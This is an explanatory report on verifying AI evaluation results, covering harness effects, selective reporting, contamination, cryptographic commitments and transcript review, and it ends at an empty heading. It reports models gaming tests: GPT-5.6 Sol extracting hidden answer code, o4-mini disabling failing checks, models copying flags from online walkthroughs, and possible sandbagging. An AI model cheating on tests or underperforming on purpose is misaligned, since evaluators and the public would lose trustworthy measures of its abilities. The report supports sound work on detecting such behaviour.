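# How to verify AI evaluation results reported by other companies and states

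## What would make a reported evaluation result authentic?

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The evaluator gives the model a set of questions or tasks, marks its answers and reports a score. The companies that build the models run many of these tests themselves and publish the scores at release. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) points out that benchmark scores inform purchases, shape public trust and influence policy. Yet readers of these self-reported results often have little to go on except the company's word. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a catalogue of checking methods, rates self-reporting as easy to arrange but as providing "very little confidence on its own".

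In terms borrowed from computer security, the Prover is the company or state that reports a result and wants others to believe it, and the Verifier is the party that wants to know whether the result is genuine. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) applies these terms to treaties, where the Prover may be a government.

Some tests measure capability, meaning what a model can do at its best. The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions on practical laboratory virology and focuses on working out why an experiment failed. When SecureBio gave it to a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model scored 52.0% and outperformed every human expert who had taken the test. Safety tests measure what a model does when a user asks for help it ought to withhold. SecureBio's BioTIER has 542 prompts,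 some of which a model should refuse and some of which it should answer. According to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, OpenAI's next flagship refused 66% of the high-risk prompts, compared with over 90% for the best models, and answered 99% of the safe ones.

### What a score depends on

The 52.0% score reflects both GPT-5.5 and the entire setup used to test it.

The core of an AI product is its weights, the very large file of numbers that training produces. The company adds a system prompt (standing instructions that the user does not see) and filters that block some requests. Wang and colleagues sent identical prompts to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the ordinary chat website and through the API, the interface that other software uses to reach a model. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, API scores were 3.4 percentage points higher on average. For ChatGPT,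 the gap was comparable to the difference between GPT 5.3 and GPT 5.4.

The harness, which is the software around a model during a test, matters more. It includes the model's prompts, tools, memory, and limits on time and attempts. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) cites Claude Opus 4.5, which scored 45.9% on a software-engineering test under a standard harness and 55.4% under Anthropic's own. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) gives another example, from a set of unfamiliar puzzle games. On the same benchmark, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored 62.7% under the standard harness and 99.9% under one that uses OpenAI's own memory features.

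A result also depends on elicitation, the effort someone makes to draw out a model's best performance. Under ARC Prize's standard harness, Astra scored 17.5% at low reasoning effort and 62.7% at the maximum. OpenAI tested its August release of GPT-5.6 Sol for safety at the lowest reasoning setting, because most usage happens there, and for capability at the highest, to get an upper bound. Both reasons are decent, but the safety and capability scores apply to the model at different reasoning settings.

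The name of a test does not fully specify how a score was produced. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives a Virology Capabilities Test score for text-only questions, and discloses that this leaves out 172 of what it counts as 279 questions. Scores also depend on the grader, which is often another AI model when answers are free-form. In *Benchmark Factory* (2026), a grader from a different model family produced the same ranking but scores about 11.5 points higher. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reran one AI grader with nothing altered, and the total moved by about a point while 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed.

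Last, somebody chooses which runs to publish. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) describes 26 ways to give the same multiple-choice test, all of which appear in published work. They differ only in the order of the options, the format of the prompt and the method of scoring. An evaluator can therefore change a score by choosing among defensible methods, whether or not they mean to mislead.

### Five links

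A reported result has the form "model M scored S on test T". It is authentic if the named model produced it on the named test under the stated conditions, and the Prover reports it without misleading omissions. This definition has five requirements, any of which can fail while the other four hold: identity, execution, completeness, effort and continuity.

One invented example can illustrate all of them. A company reports that its model, Heron, scored 22% on a 300-question test of knowledge useful for making biological weapons, where experts average 40%. The low score suggests that Heron has less of this dangerous knowledge than experts do, and the company releases it without special safeguards.

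A result reported for Heron is authentic only if the company tested Heron. It may instead have tested a smaller model from the same family, or a checkpoint (a saved copy of the weights) from a month earlier. Outside evaluators can also be unsure which model they tested. SecureBio could report only that it tested a checkpoint of GPT-5.6 Sol "that was stated to be the representative launch candidate". *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a model's identifier does not specify the configuration that a claim is about, although people assume it does.

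One requirement is execution, meaning that the company ran the test the way it describes. The harness might have cut Heron's answers off after two hundred words, and the grader might have marked the truncated answers wrong. Or nobody might have run the test at all. Such failures can happen without anyone lying. *Position* (2026), a paper on how evaluation scores go stale, reports that a mismatch between two parts of a harness caused it to silently record every script failure as a success.

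A complete result is one where the company has not left out inconvenient runs. Suppose Heron's runs scatter around an average of 30% with a standard deviation of two points. The lowest of twenty runs will typically land near 26%, and if the company also picks among prompt formats and graders, it may be able to get 22%. The published number would still be a true record of a real run. Readers can seldom see what is missing, because developers describe even the same test differently. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked model reports against a list of things a reader would need to know, and found that the report on Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fully or partly met at most 5 of 19 applicable criteria for any one evaluation.

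Checking effort means asking whether Heron was held back or specially prepared for the test. The simplest way to hold a model back is to let it refuse questions. On SecureBio's test of knowledge about human pathogens, Claude Opus 4 refused over 90% of the questions and GPT-5.4 refused 35%, yet both did better than the GPT-5.5 checkpoint on the questions they answered. Counting refusals as wrong answers therefore understates what a model knows, so evaluators ask for a "railfree" or "helpful-only" version, with its filters off and no learned tendency to refuse. Deliberate underperformance on a test is called sandbagging, and it may come from the developer's design or from the model itself. Special preparation can instead inflate a result, because a model whose training data contained the questions or answers (contamination) can recite them.

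In *Position*, a paper on outside evaluation, Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) compare a developer making its AI system behave differently during a test with the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software inferred that a car was on the test stand from the steering wheel, speed, engine running time and air pressure, and cleaned up the exhaust only then. Bucknall et al. note that an AI developer doesn't need software to detect a test, since it usually knows when one is taking place and controls the system throughout.

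Continuity means that the Heron people are using now is the model that was tested. The best-behaved version of a model may not be the most useful one, so a developer has a motive to test the first and sell the second. Serving or testing a different model from the one named is called model substitution. Continuity also fails when a product changes after testing without any intent to deceive. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* reports that refusals by Gemini 3.1 Pro on the prompts it should refuse rose by almost 30% within three months, under the same model name, because of new API-level refusals. The change made the product safer, but a buyer relying on an earlier test would still have been misinformed.

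A Prover who wants to cheat has to break only one link, and will pick the one that the Verifier watches least. Baker and colleagues make the same argument about their subgoals for verification between states. If a regulator has perfect proof that the weights were Heron's but cannot tell whether Heron deliberately underperformed, the regulator still does not know what Heron can do.

### Who gains from which lie

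Heron's maker wants a low score, but a company selling a coding assistant wants a high one, and the same firm may want both at the same time on different tests. A seller gains by overstating capability, while a developer under regulation or a state under a treaty limit gains by understating danger. A state might also exaggerate its capabilities to impress a rival. On safety tests like BioTIER, the temptation is instead to report too many refusals of dangerous requests.

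A high score is harder to fake than a low one. To fake a high score on questions nobody outside has seen, the Prover needs correct answers from a stronger model, a person or a leaked answer sheet, whereas any model can fail. So a Verifier should look hardest at identity, contamination and the choice of runs when the claimed score is high, and should start with effort when the claim is modest, like Heron's.

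How much the Verifier can examine depends on who it is. A customer can buy access, try the product on its own work, and switch to another supplier, but it never sees the weights or the discarded runs. The US telecommunications agency NTIA argued in *Proof of Claims and Trustworthiness* (2024) that developers should have to prove that their systems perform as claimed. It suggested that one way to do this is certification by an independent body, which would first require an independent evaluation.

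A regulator may have the legal power to demand documents, but much outside testing still rests on voluntary agreements. Bucknall and colleagues observe that evaluators have very little bargaining power in these agreements, because a developer who dislikes the terms can walk away. METR (2026), an organisation that tests frontier models, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement that required OpenAI's communications and legal staff to approve the published account. METR reports that it changed no conclusions as a result, but it also tells readers not to treat the exercise as robust formal oversight.

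Rival states trust each other even less. The Prover owns the building, employs the staff and may control the supply of chips, and the Verifier is the party it least wants near its weights. Arms control offers two precedents, inspection by an international body and direct inspection of each other by the United States and the Soviet Union, but neither involved a secret that someone could copy onto a disk.

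### Authentic and valid

If all five links hold for Heron, the 22% is authentic. Whether it means that Heron could not help someone build a weapon depends on how well the 300 quiz questions capture the help such a person would need. An authentic result may well be invalid, meaning that it does not measure what it is said to measure.

For example, METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol produced three authentic figures, none of which METR considers a robust measurement. Each estimates the model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that the model completes half the time. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested on the same harness, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. Its time horizon is about 11.3 hours if METR counts the cheating attempts as failures, 71 hours if it excludes them, and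 more than 270 hours if it counts them as successes.

Comparisons can go wrong in the same way. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* recounts that Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 circulated widely beside a 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, including in TNW's own coverage. Both scores were real, but they came from different harnesses.

Methods like those Baker and colleagues survey check whether a reported result is authentic. As they acknowledge, even robust proof that a model scores below some threshold leaves open whether the threshold addresses the danger. Whether the model tried its best is closest to the border between these two questions. If a model underperforms of its own accord, the company may have reported everything honestly and still published a misleading number.

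### Fingerprints and signatures

Three cryptographic tools come up in nearly every proposal for checking results. One is the hash, which acts as a fingerprint of a file. A standard hash function turns any file, from a one-line note to a terabyte of model weights, into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and even a tiny change to the file gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to build a second file with the same hash or to work out a file's contents from its hash.

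Whoever publishes a hash in advance has made a commitment: the file is now fixed, though still secret. If the company publishes the hash of Heron's weights on Monday, it cannot present other weights on Friday as the ones it meant. (Short secrets need more care. Anyone can hash all the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and see which one matches a committed test score, so the committing party first adds a long random string.)

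A digital signature lets readers check who issued a statement and whether anyone has altered it since. The issuer signs with a private key that nobody else has, and anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature. A company can still sign a result it knows is false, but it cannot later deny having issued it. *Beyond Training* (2026) examined the evaluation services of Amazon, OpenAI and Google and found that none of them cryptographically signs its results.

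*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) shows how a public agency that marks grant applications with an AI model can combine these measures. Before marking starts, the agency signs a list of hashes covering the approved model, the marking rubric, the prompt template and the software, and stores it in a public log so that it cannot quietly change the rules afterwards. Heron's maker could do the same and also commit to the number of runs, which would help with completeness. If the hash of the weights then matches at training, at the test and in the product, the evidence for identity and continuity is much stronger.

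A Prover who owns the machine that computes the hash and runs the test can hash one file and run another. Proposals such as *Attestable Audits* (2025) therefore put the whole test inside a secure enclave, a hardware-isolated part of a processor designed so that the machine's operator cannot read or alter its contents.

### Both sides have secrets

Bucknall and colleagues explain why neither side will agree to the simple remedy of letting the Verifier see everything. The model owner wants to protect the weights, which cost tens of millions of dollars or more to produce, as well as the architecture, the training methods and data, and the details of its safeguards. Between states, the weights may also be a matter of national security. The evaluator wants much of this information, including proof of which version it is testing, a copy without safeguards, and sometimes access to the model's internals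 or training data.

The evaluator also needs to keep its questions secret. If the model's owner sees them, they can end up in the next round of training, making the test invalid. Questions about pathogens or cyberattacks may also be dangerous in themselves. But the owner wants assurance that the evaluator is staying within agreed bounds, and the obvious way to get it is to watch the evaluation, which could reveal the questions.

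Bucknall and colleagues describe this using sets. P_M is what the model owner wants to keep private, and R_E is what the evaluator requires from the owner. P_E is what the evaluator wants to keep private, and R_M is what the owner requires from the evaluator. If P_M and R_E overlap, there is a privacy problem. If P_E and R_M also overlap, the problem is mutual, and a concession by one side cannot solve it.

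In ordinary practice, the evaluator sends its questions through an API that the model's owner runs, so the owner can see the questions while keeping the weights private. Some developers offer to retain no data, but Bucknall and colleagues doubt that an evaluator could verify this. The makers of the ARC-AGI tests responded to this risk by using a "semi-private" set of questions for commercial models and holding back the fully private set. To test Heron this way, the regulator would have to give 300 questions about biological weapons to the company whose honesty it wants to check. A double-blind evaluation, in which the evaluator cannot see the weights and the owner cannot see the questions, would avoid this.

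## How have reported results misled people?

In each dispute described here, a model did get the reported score on the test. The headline misled people by leaving out information such as how many attempts came before the published one, which version of the model took the test, or what the harness allowed the model to do.

### Choosing the best of many attempts

Chatbot Arena is a public leaderboard where anyone can type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical method called the Bradley-Terry model turns the votes into ratings that account for the strength of each model's opponents. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) drew on records of about two million of these contests and found that some companies were entering many unreleased variants under disguised names and did not have to make all of them public. Meta had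 27 private variants on the main leaderboard shortly before it released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, and Google had 10.

Picking the best of many scores inflates the result even if all the models are equally good. Suppose a company has 27 models, each of which would answer 70% of questions correctly in the long run. On a test of 500 questions, their scores would vary by chance around 70%, with a standard error of √(0.7 × 0.3 / 500), or about 2 percentage points. The highest of 27 random draws from a bell curve is, on average, about 2 standard errors above the mean. The company can therefore expect its best score to be about 74%, 4 points above each model's long-run accuracy.

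This gain grows more slowly as attempts are added. It is about 1 point for the better of two attempts, about 3 for the best of ten, and only about 5 for the best of a hundred. The calculation assumes that each model's luck is independent, but variants of one model tend to get the same questions wrong, which makes the gain smaller. The calculation illustrates the effect but does not model Arena ratings, which come from votes rather than a fixed list of questions.

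The size of companies' gains on the Arena itself is disputed. Singh and colleagues simulated the gain, but their paper gives two figures that are hard to reconcile. In one passage, testing 10 variants adds about 100 rating points, while in another, testing 20 adds about 50. LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, replied in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on the width of the bell curve from which ratings are drawn, which the researchers chose arbitrarily. LMArena estimates a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, which shrinks to zero as new votes arrive.

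Singh and colleagues also tested this on the live leaderboard. Several of them work at Cohere, an AI developer that competes on it, and they entered two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling LMArena that the copies were identical. One was rated 1069 and the other 1052, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the margins of error overlap and that the gap is ordinary noise. That is true, but a company that can publish whichever copy did better can use that noise to raise its published rating. When the researchers entered two different versions of a larger model, both serious candidates for release, the ratings were 1097 and 1059, with nine models in between.

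LMArena has a stronger argument when it says that luck matters less once a model is public and new votes come in. It also says that any developer may test as many variants as LMArena's system can handle, and that a good benchmark should help companies find their best model. If a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, LMArena planned to mark the rating as provisional until 2,000 new votes had arrived. In an earlier reply, LMArena had stressed that it publishes a score only for the model a company releases. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about language models, was disappointed by that reply. He objected that this policy lets companies submit dozens of models, release the top scorer and keep the other scores secret.

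### A version made for the leaderboard

Collecting new votes corrects for luck, but not for a model tuned to win votes. Meta entered "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental" on Chatbot Arena, a version of Llama 4 Maverick that it had optimised for conversation. The public could only download a different version.

After complaints, LMArena published more than 2,000 head-to-head contests so that people could judge for themselves. In a statement that Willison (2025) reproduces, LMArena said Meta should have made it clearer that the version tested was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". LMArena then rated the downloadable version, which ranked below several older rivals, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, according to AiNews.

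Meta replied that it experiments with many variants and that this one was optimised for chat. heise online's *Meta cheats on Llama 4 benchmark* points out that the leaderboard's rules did not specifically forbid customised versions, and that the name included the word "Experimental". But readers were not told that the rating did not apply to the model they could download. People came away with a false belief about Maverick even though the votes were real and the entry's label was accurate.

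### Launch figures that kept changing

A company can also revise its figures after publishing them. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's hallucination rate, or how often the model makes things up, was 4.2% in the first copy, 2% a few hours later, and 4.2% again by the next day. On the hardest tier of the FrontierMath mathematics benchmark, the score listed for Anthropic's rival model, Fable 5.1, went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%.

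OpenAI told Forlini that most evaluation results vary by a few percentage points with the exact checkpoint, harness and run, and that it had made fixes so the numbers would be its best estimate. Some of the changes also favoured Anthropic, whose Fable 5.1 and Opus 5 each gained between one and two points on a healthcare test. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads evaluation research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised, because the model and the test settings are often still changing in the last days before a launch. He would like companies to report what changed whenever they revise a figure.

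Two Stanford researchers, Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, were more suspicious. They pointed out that a company can quickly rerun an evaluation under different conditions and that a higher score helps its marketing. They also found that Astra's system card, the technical document that should explain the tests, does not even give the number of items in the hallucination test.

Fable 5.1's fall of nearly ten points amounts to four answers, so it may be noise. Epoch AI, the research institute behind FrontierMath, lists 43 problems in the hardest tier, two of them public. Fable 5.1's percentages match 36, then 32, then 34 correct answers out of the other 41, with each problem worth 2.4 points. Astra's 97.6% would be 40 out of 41.

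Astra's score on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzle games also changed, from 98.6% in OpenAI's draft for journalists to 99.99% in the live post, but probably for a different reason. When ARC Prize tested Astra at six levels of reasoning effort, using the harness with OpenAI's memory features, it measured 98.6% at the maximum level and 99.9% two levels lower. OpenAI states in the post that its scores are the highest at any effort level. If the new figure comes from a different level, OpenAI followed its stated rule, but that rule picks the best of several attempts. Here that added only about a point, because Astra scored above 96% at every level.

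### The same test under different conditions

OpenAI announced in December 2024 that its o3 model could solve over 25% of the problems in FrontierMath, when rival models solved less than 2%. In April 2025, after OpenAI released o3, Epoch AI ran the test itself and got about 10%.

BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* quotes OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, as saying at the launch that the company was seeing the higher figure internally "in aggressive test-time compute settings", meaning that OpenAI had let the model use an unusually large amount of computation on the problems. The version it later sold used less computation, and OpenAI said it had tuned that version for speed, according to Gülen (2025), *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. The test may also have changed, since TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s o3* reports that FrontierMath had a different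 set of problems by the time Epoch AI ran it.

The 25% score could therefore be genuine for the model that OpenAI tested in December. But it was a poor guide to the model that customers got in April, and Chen's qualification did not spread as widely as the score. The model, the computing and the problems may all have differed between the two tests, so the scores cannot show how much of the gap came from each.

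The causes are easier to separate with ARC-AGI-3, because testers ran the same model under two harnesses. The standard one discards the model's private reasoning after every move in a game. The model can still see a record of its moves and brief notes, but the oldest part disappears when the record exceeds 175,000 characters. OpenAI compares this to asking the model to work out the game anew each time. OpenAI's own harness keeps the reasoning and summarizes the record when it gets too long. On the public games, this raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score from 13.3% to 38.3%.

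For Astra, the memory features mattered even more than the reasoning setting. ARC Prize found that it scored 96.7% with reasoning effort set to none in the harness with those features, and 62.7% at maximum effort in the standard one. The effect extends beyond OpenAI's models. TNW reports that Claude Opus 5 went from 30.2% to clearing every level with a harness Nvidia built.

OpenAI argues that its settings better represent what users get because its products use them. ARC Prize prefers to test all models in the same plain harness so that companies can be compared fairly, and it now publishes both scores with labels. Both are right, since someone buying Astra to use with those memory features can go by the higher score, while someone comparing it with GPT-5.6 Sol needs the score from the standard harness. A Verifier that repeats an honest company's test in a plainer harness may get a far lower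 score and wrongly suspect the company of lying.

Scoring rules can change a result as much as the harness can. METR produced three estimates of GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon from the same data, ranging from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours. METR considers it cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a strategy that the task forbids, instead of solving the task as intended. Its standard rule counts these attempts as failures and gives the lowest estimate, 11.3 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 40 hours.

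If METR excludes the cheating attempts, it has no data for several of the long tasks that would be most informative. The resulting estimate has an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, and the upper end is more than five years of full-time work. METR instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to judge that the model was not far beyond its rivals. The outside evaluation therefore depended partly on the developer's own results.

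### Questions the model has already seen

FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, which should stop models from picking up the answers on the web. Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI had funded the benchmark and had apparently instructed Epoch AI to keep this secret until the day OpenAI unveiled o3. Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* confirms that OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and concedes that Epoch AI did not communicate clearly enough about the relationship. OpenAI still has exclusive access to part of the benchmark. Nothing in these accounts shows that OpenAI trained o3 on the problems, but keeping problems off the web does not prevent a company that already has them from training on them.

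In *Benchmarking Benchmark Leakage in Large Language Models* (2024), Xu and colleagues checked 31 models for signs that they had been trained on GSM8K and MATH, two widely used sets of mathematics problems. They measured perplexity, which is how poorly a model predicts the text of the written solution, and how often the model could continue the text exactly for the next 5 or 10 tokens (words or parts of words). A model that can reproduce the next ten tokens of a test question was probably trained on that question. *Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) summarises the result as strong evidence of leakage in roughly half of the models.

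A model that has seen the test questions in training may not score much higher as a result. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) measured the gain by training small language models from scratch on ordinary text mixed with 0 to 3,162 copies of the 5,000 MATH test problems and their solutions. With 10 copies or fewer, the models scored about as badly as those that had seen none. At around 100 copies, the scores jumped to the ceiling.

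The models had memorised the answers without learning any mathematics. When the researchers reworded the problems, or kept the wording and changed the numbers, every model's score fell back to nearly zero. Randomness in the models' output also made the memorised answers less reliable. A language model picks each token partly at random, and a setting called temperature controls how much. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40. Contamination also helped less on problems with long solutions, because the models had more chances to stray from the memorised text.

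A hundred copies is far more than a model would probably see from a few stray copies on the web. MATH's test set is about 1.4 million tokens long, and Schaeffer and colleagues trained their largest model on roughly 7 billion tokens, so a hundred copies make up about 2% of its training data. For the smallest model, the share is about 20%. Yet even one copy made most of the models better at predicting the test solutions than the researchers estimate they would have become with unlimited training on clean text. This may be why checks like Xu and colleagues' can find leakage in a model whose score has barely benefited from it.

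The experiment shows convincingly that contamination alone can produce a high score, but not how many points to subtract from a commercial model's published result. The largest model in the experiment had 344 million parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up the weights), which is tiny by current standards. Bigger models gained more from the same number of copies, but further training on fresh text diluted the effect, and commercial developers train on a great deal of text.

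Companies can also train on material that resembles the test. Singh and colleagues trained a model on different mixtures of data and tested it on ArenaHard, a fixed set of 500 prompts in the style of Chatbot Arena. Raising the share of Arena data from zero to 70% lifted the model's win rate from 23.5% to 49.9%, with little benefit on other tasks. LMArena objects that ArenaHard uses an AI judge instead of human votes, so the gain may not carry over to the real leaderboard. The experiment still shows how a developer could improve on one kind of test without seeing any of its questions. Trask and colleagues propose keeping questions inside a secure enclave, which would prevent copying but not this kind of training.

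### Errors in the test

Sometimes a developer reports everything correctly, but the test itself contains errors. In June 2026, Epoch AI released an update to FrontierMath that addressed errors in 42% of its problems. The two disputed o3 scores, OpenAI's 25% and Epoch AI's 10%, both predate this update.

Schaeffer and colleagues found another fault while preparing their experiment. They ran the official solutions to the MATH problems through the LM Evaluation Harness, free testing software from the research group EleutherAI. The solutions scored only about 70% because the software failed to recognise some correct answers. The researchers worked with its developers on a fix that raised the score to 100%. They warn that some MATH scores from before 23 August 2025 may be wrong because of the fault.

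A Verifier who repeated one of those tests with the same software would have got the same wrong score and correctly concluded that the report was authentic, even though the result was not valid.

### Motive and error

The Llama 4 case is the only one with an admission from inside the company. Meta denied in 2025 that it had artificially boosted the scores. Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist, later told the Financial Times that the results "were fudged a little bit" and, according to The Decoder, that the team had used different models for different benchmarks. LeCun was leaving to found his own company and was generally critical of Meta, but his account fits what LMArena had already established about Maverick.

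In the other cases, it is unclear whether anyone meant to mislead. OpenAI reversed some of its changes to the Astra post, and Chen stated the main condition behind the o3 figure aloud when he announced it. But even honest mistakes can bias results in one direction. OpenAI was puzzled by GPT-5.6 Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3, so it examined the model's attempts and found harness settings that were hurting its performance. A company that gets a surprisingly high score has much less reason to look for a fault. If companies investigate only their disappointing results, their published scores will be too high on average, even if every employee is honest.

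These disputes mostly concern models that looked more capable than they were, and none involves a developer that made a dangerous model look safe. The closest case is in Forlini's account, which says OpenAI raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on a cybersecurity test from 5.5% to 11.5%, then considered changing it back because the higher score came from a reasoning level that it does not sell. The lower score is right for customers, but a government that wants to know what the model could do if someone stole the weights needs the higher one.

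No such case appears here, but that is little comfort, because overstated capability is much easier to catch. Outsiders exposed the problems with Maverick and o3 by testing the versions that the public could use. A safety result in OpenAI's launch post for Astra is harder to check. OpenAI built a new test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and Astra did so 0% of the time. To repeat the comparison, an outsider would need the test and a copy of Sol with the safeguards removed, and an ordinary customer account provides neither.

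## What can be learned from the published report and from running the test again?

Most outsiders have no way to check a safety result like OpenAI's 0% for Astra, but many published scores are easier to examine. Anyone can read what a company released about a test, and anyone who has the questions and access to the model can run the test again. Neither requires special hardware or a treaty. How much a Verifier can check depends largely on what the company published.

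### What a checkable report contains

If a company reports only that Heron, the invented model from earlier, scored 22% on a 300-question test of weapons knowledge, nobody can check the claim. To repeat the test, a Verifier needs to know which version of the weights the company used, the details of the harness and the rule for marking answers.

The report also has to state how many attempts the model got and how the company counted them. Suppose a model solves a task 30% of the time. If it gets five independent attempts and any success counts, it will pass 83% of the time (1 − 0.7⁵), so the company could correctly report either figure for the same model.

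For a low score like Heron's, elicitation matters most. The report should state whether the company tested a version that doesn't refuse, how much reasoning it allowed, and how long anyone spent looking for better prompts. It should also give the score's uncertainty. Heron's 22% means 66 correct answers out of 300, with a standard error of √(0.22 × 0.78 / 300), or 2.4 percentage points, so its long-run score could plausibly be anywhere from 17% to 27%.

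Item-level results list which questions the model got right, so a reader can add up the score independently and may spot faults in how the test was run. For example, if Heron failed nearly every question that needs a long answer, the harness may have been cutting its answers off. Transcripts provide more detail because they record everything the model wrote and did on each question.

Researchers have proposed several standards for such reports, including *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), which covers tests of chemical and biological dangers. A reader gives a report one point for each criterion it satisfies, half a point for each it partly satisfies, and nothing for the rest. The score measures disclosure, so a company could get full marks with invented numbers. But it would have to invent them in detail, and detailed claims are easier to refute.

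*Audit Cards* (2025) proposes a checklist covering the circumstances of an evaluation and the constraints on the people doing it. Readers need to know about constraints such as METR's agreement to let OpenAI's legal staff approve its account of GPT-5.6 Sol.

*Every Eval Ever* (2026) defines a common data format for evaluation results. Each record includes who ran the evaluation, which model they tested, which settings they used, how they computed the score, and, optionally, the model's output for each question. If two parties use the format and get different scores, a Verifier can compare their settings line by line instead of searching for them in two PDFs.

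Companies' reports have often fallen well short of these standards. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* covered three reports from spring 2025 and found many gaps in Google's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro. The developers had not yet seen STREAM when they wrote them, so it would be unfair to say they ignored it. More recently, OpenAI's system card for Astra left out the number of items in its hallucination test, so readers can't tell whether chance could explain the changes in the published rate.

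Developers often publish no safety result to check. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and September 2026. According to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*, the firm could match a published safety result to a specific model in only 31 cases, and in nine of those the result was available by launch. The companies may have run tests privately. SemiAnalysis gave no comparable figure for American developers, so its count can't show whether Chinese or American companies disclose more.

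### Reading the transcripts

A transcript can show that a model got the right answer by cheating. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the AI testing centre at the US standards agency NIST, searched its old transcripts for cheating. Hamin and Edelman, who introduce the results for CAISI, say a model cheats when it exploits a gap between what the evaluator wanted to measure and how the task works.

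CAISI had too many transcripts for people to read, so it used AI models as reviewers. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) explains the procedure. Each reviewer receives the transcript, the score, the intended solution and a list of known ways to cheat on that benchmark, with examples. It returns a confidence from 1 to 10, a justification and the numbers of the suspicious messages. CAISI averages the confidence of several reviewers and counts an average of 5 or more as a detection. Staff then confirmed every successful cheat that CAISI reported.

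Some models had looked up answers. Cybench consists of 40 challenges from hacking competitions, in which the solver has to find a secret string called a flag. CAISI found three cases where OpenAI's GPT-5 took the flag or the method from a walkthrough on the web, and one where o3 did. On SWE-bench Verified, where models repair real bugs from open-source software, o3 twice read a later version of the code that already included the fix.

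Other models had satisfied the automatic grader without doing the task. OpenAI's o4-mini passed five SWE-bench Verified tasks this way. In one, it disabled a failing check in the code. On CVE-Bench, a model must attack a server through a specific known vulnerability. GPT-4o was supposed to send a crafted request that would trap the server in an endless loop, but instead flooded it with random data until it stopped responding.

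Hamin and Edelman give the share of transcripts in which cheating led to a successful solution:

| Benchmark | How the models cheated | Share of transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Finding flags or walkthroughs online | 0.3% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Reading later versions of the code | 0.1% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Disabling checks or writing code for the tests | 0.2% |
| CVE-Bench (CAISI's version) | Crashing the server by other means | 4.8% |

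These figures are lower bounds, since the reviewers may have missed cases. They also pool all the models, which hides how much cheating varies between them. The 0.2% for disabling checks comes entirely from five of o4-mini's tasks. Those five are 1% of the 498 tasks o4-mini attempted, so disabling checks raised its score by one percentage point and did not affect the other models' scores.

Models tried to cheat much more often than they succeeded. Every model tried to guess a Cybench flag at least once, and some did so on most attempts, but no guess was right.

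The search also turned up CAISI's own mistakes. A configuration file that the models could open contained a Cybench solution. CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating* also reports that the centre had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while other evaluators ran it without. The benchmark's documentation didn't settle whether to allow access, so CAISI learned of the difference by reading transcripts that the other evaluators had posted. It now runs coding tests offline.

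Reading transcripts can also show why a score is too low. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) went through 6,390 transcripts of its own tests and found refusals and faulty tools, according to its *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts*. A Verifier checking Heron's 22% would want to look for these problems.

All this assumes that the transcripts are real, but a company willing to invent a score could have a model write transcripts to match. Publishing all the transcripts would also reveal the test questions. CAISI suggests releasing a representative subset, which would keep the rest of the test secret. But if the company chooses the subset, it can pick the transcripts with the fewest problems. For a distrustful Verifier, it would be better if the company first committed to the full set by publishing its hash, and the Verifier then chose which transcripts to see.

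### Running the test again

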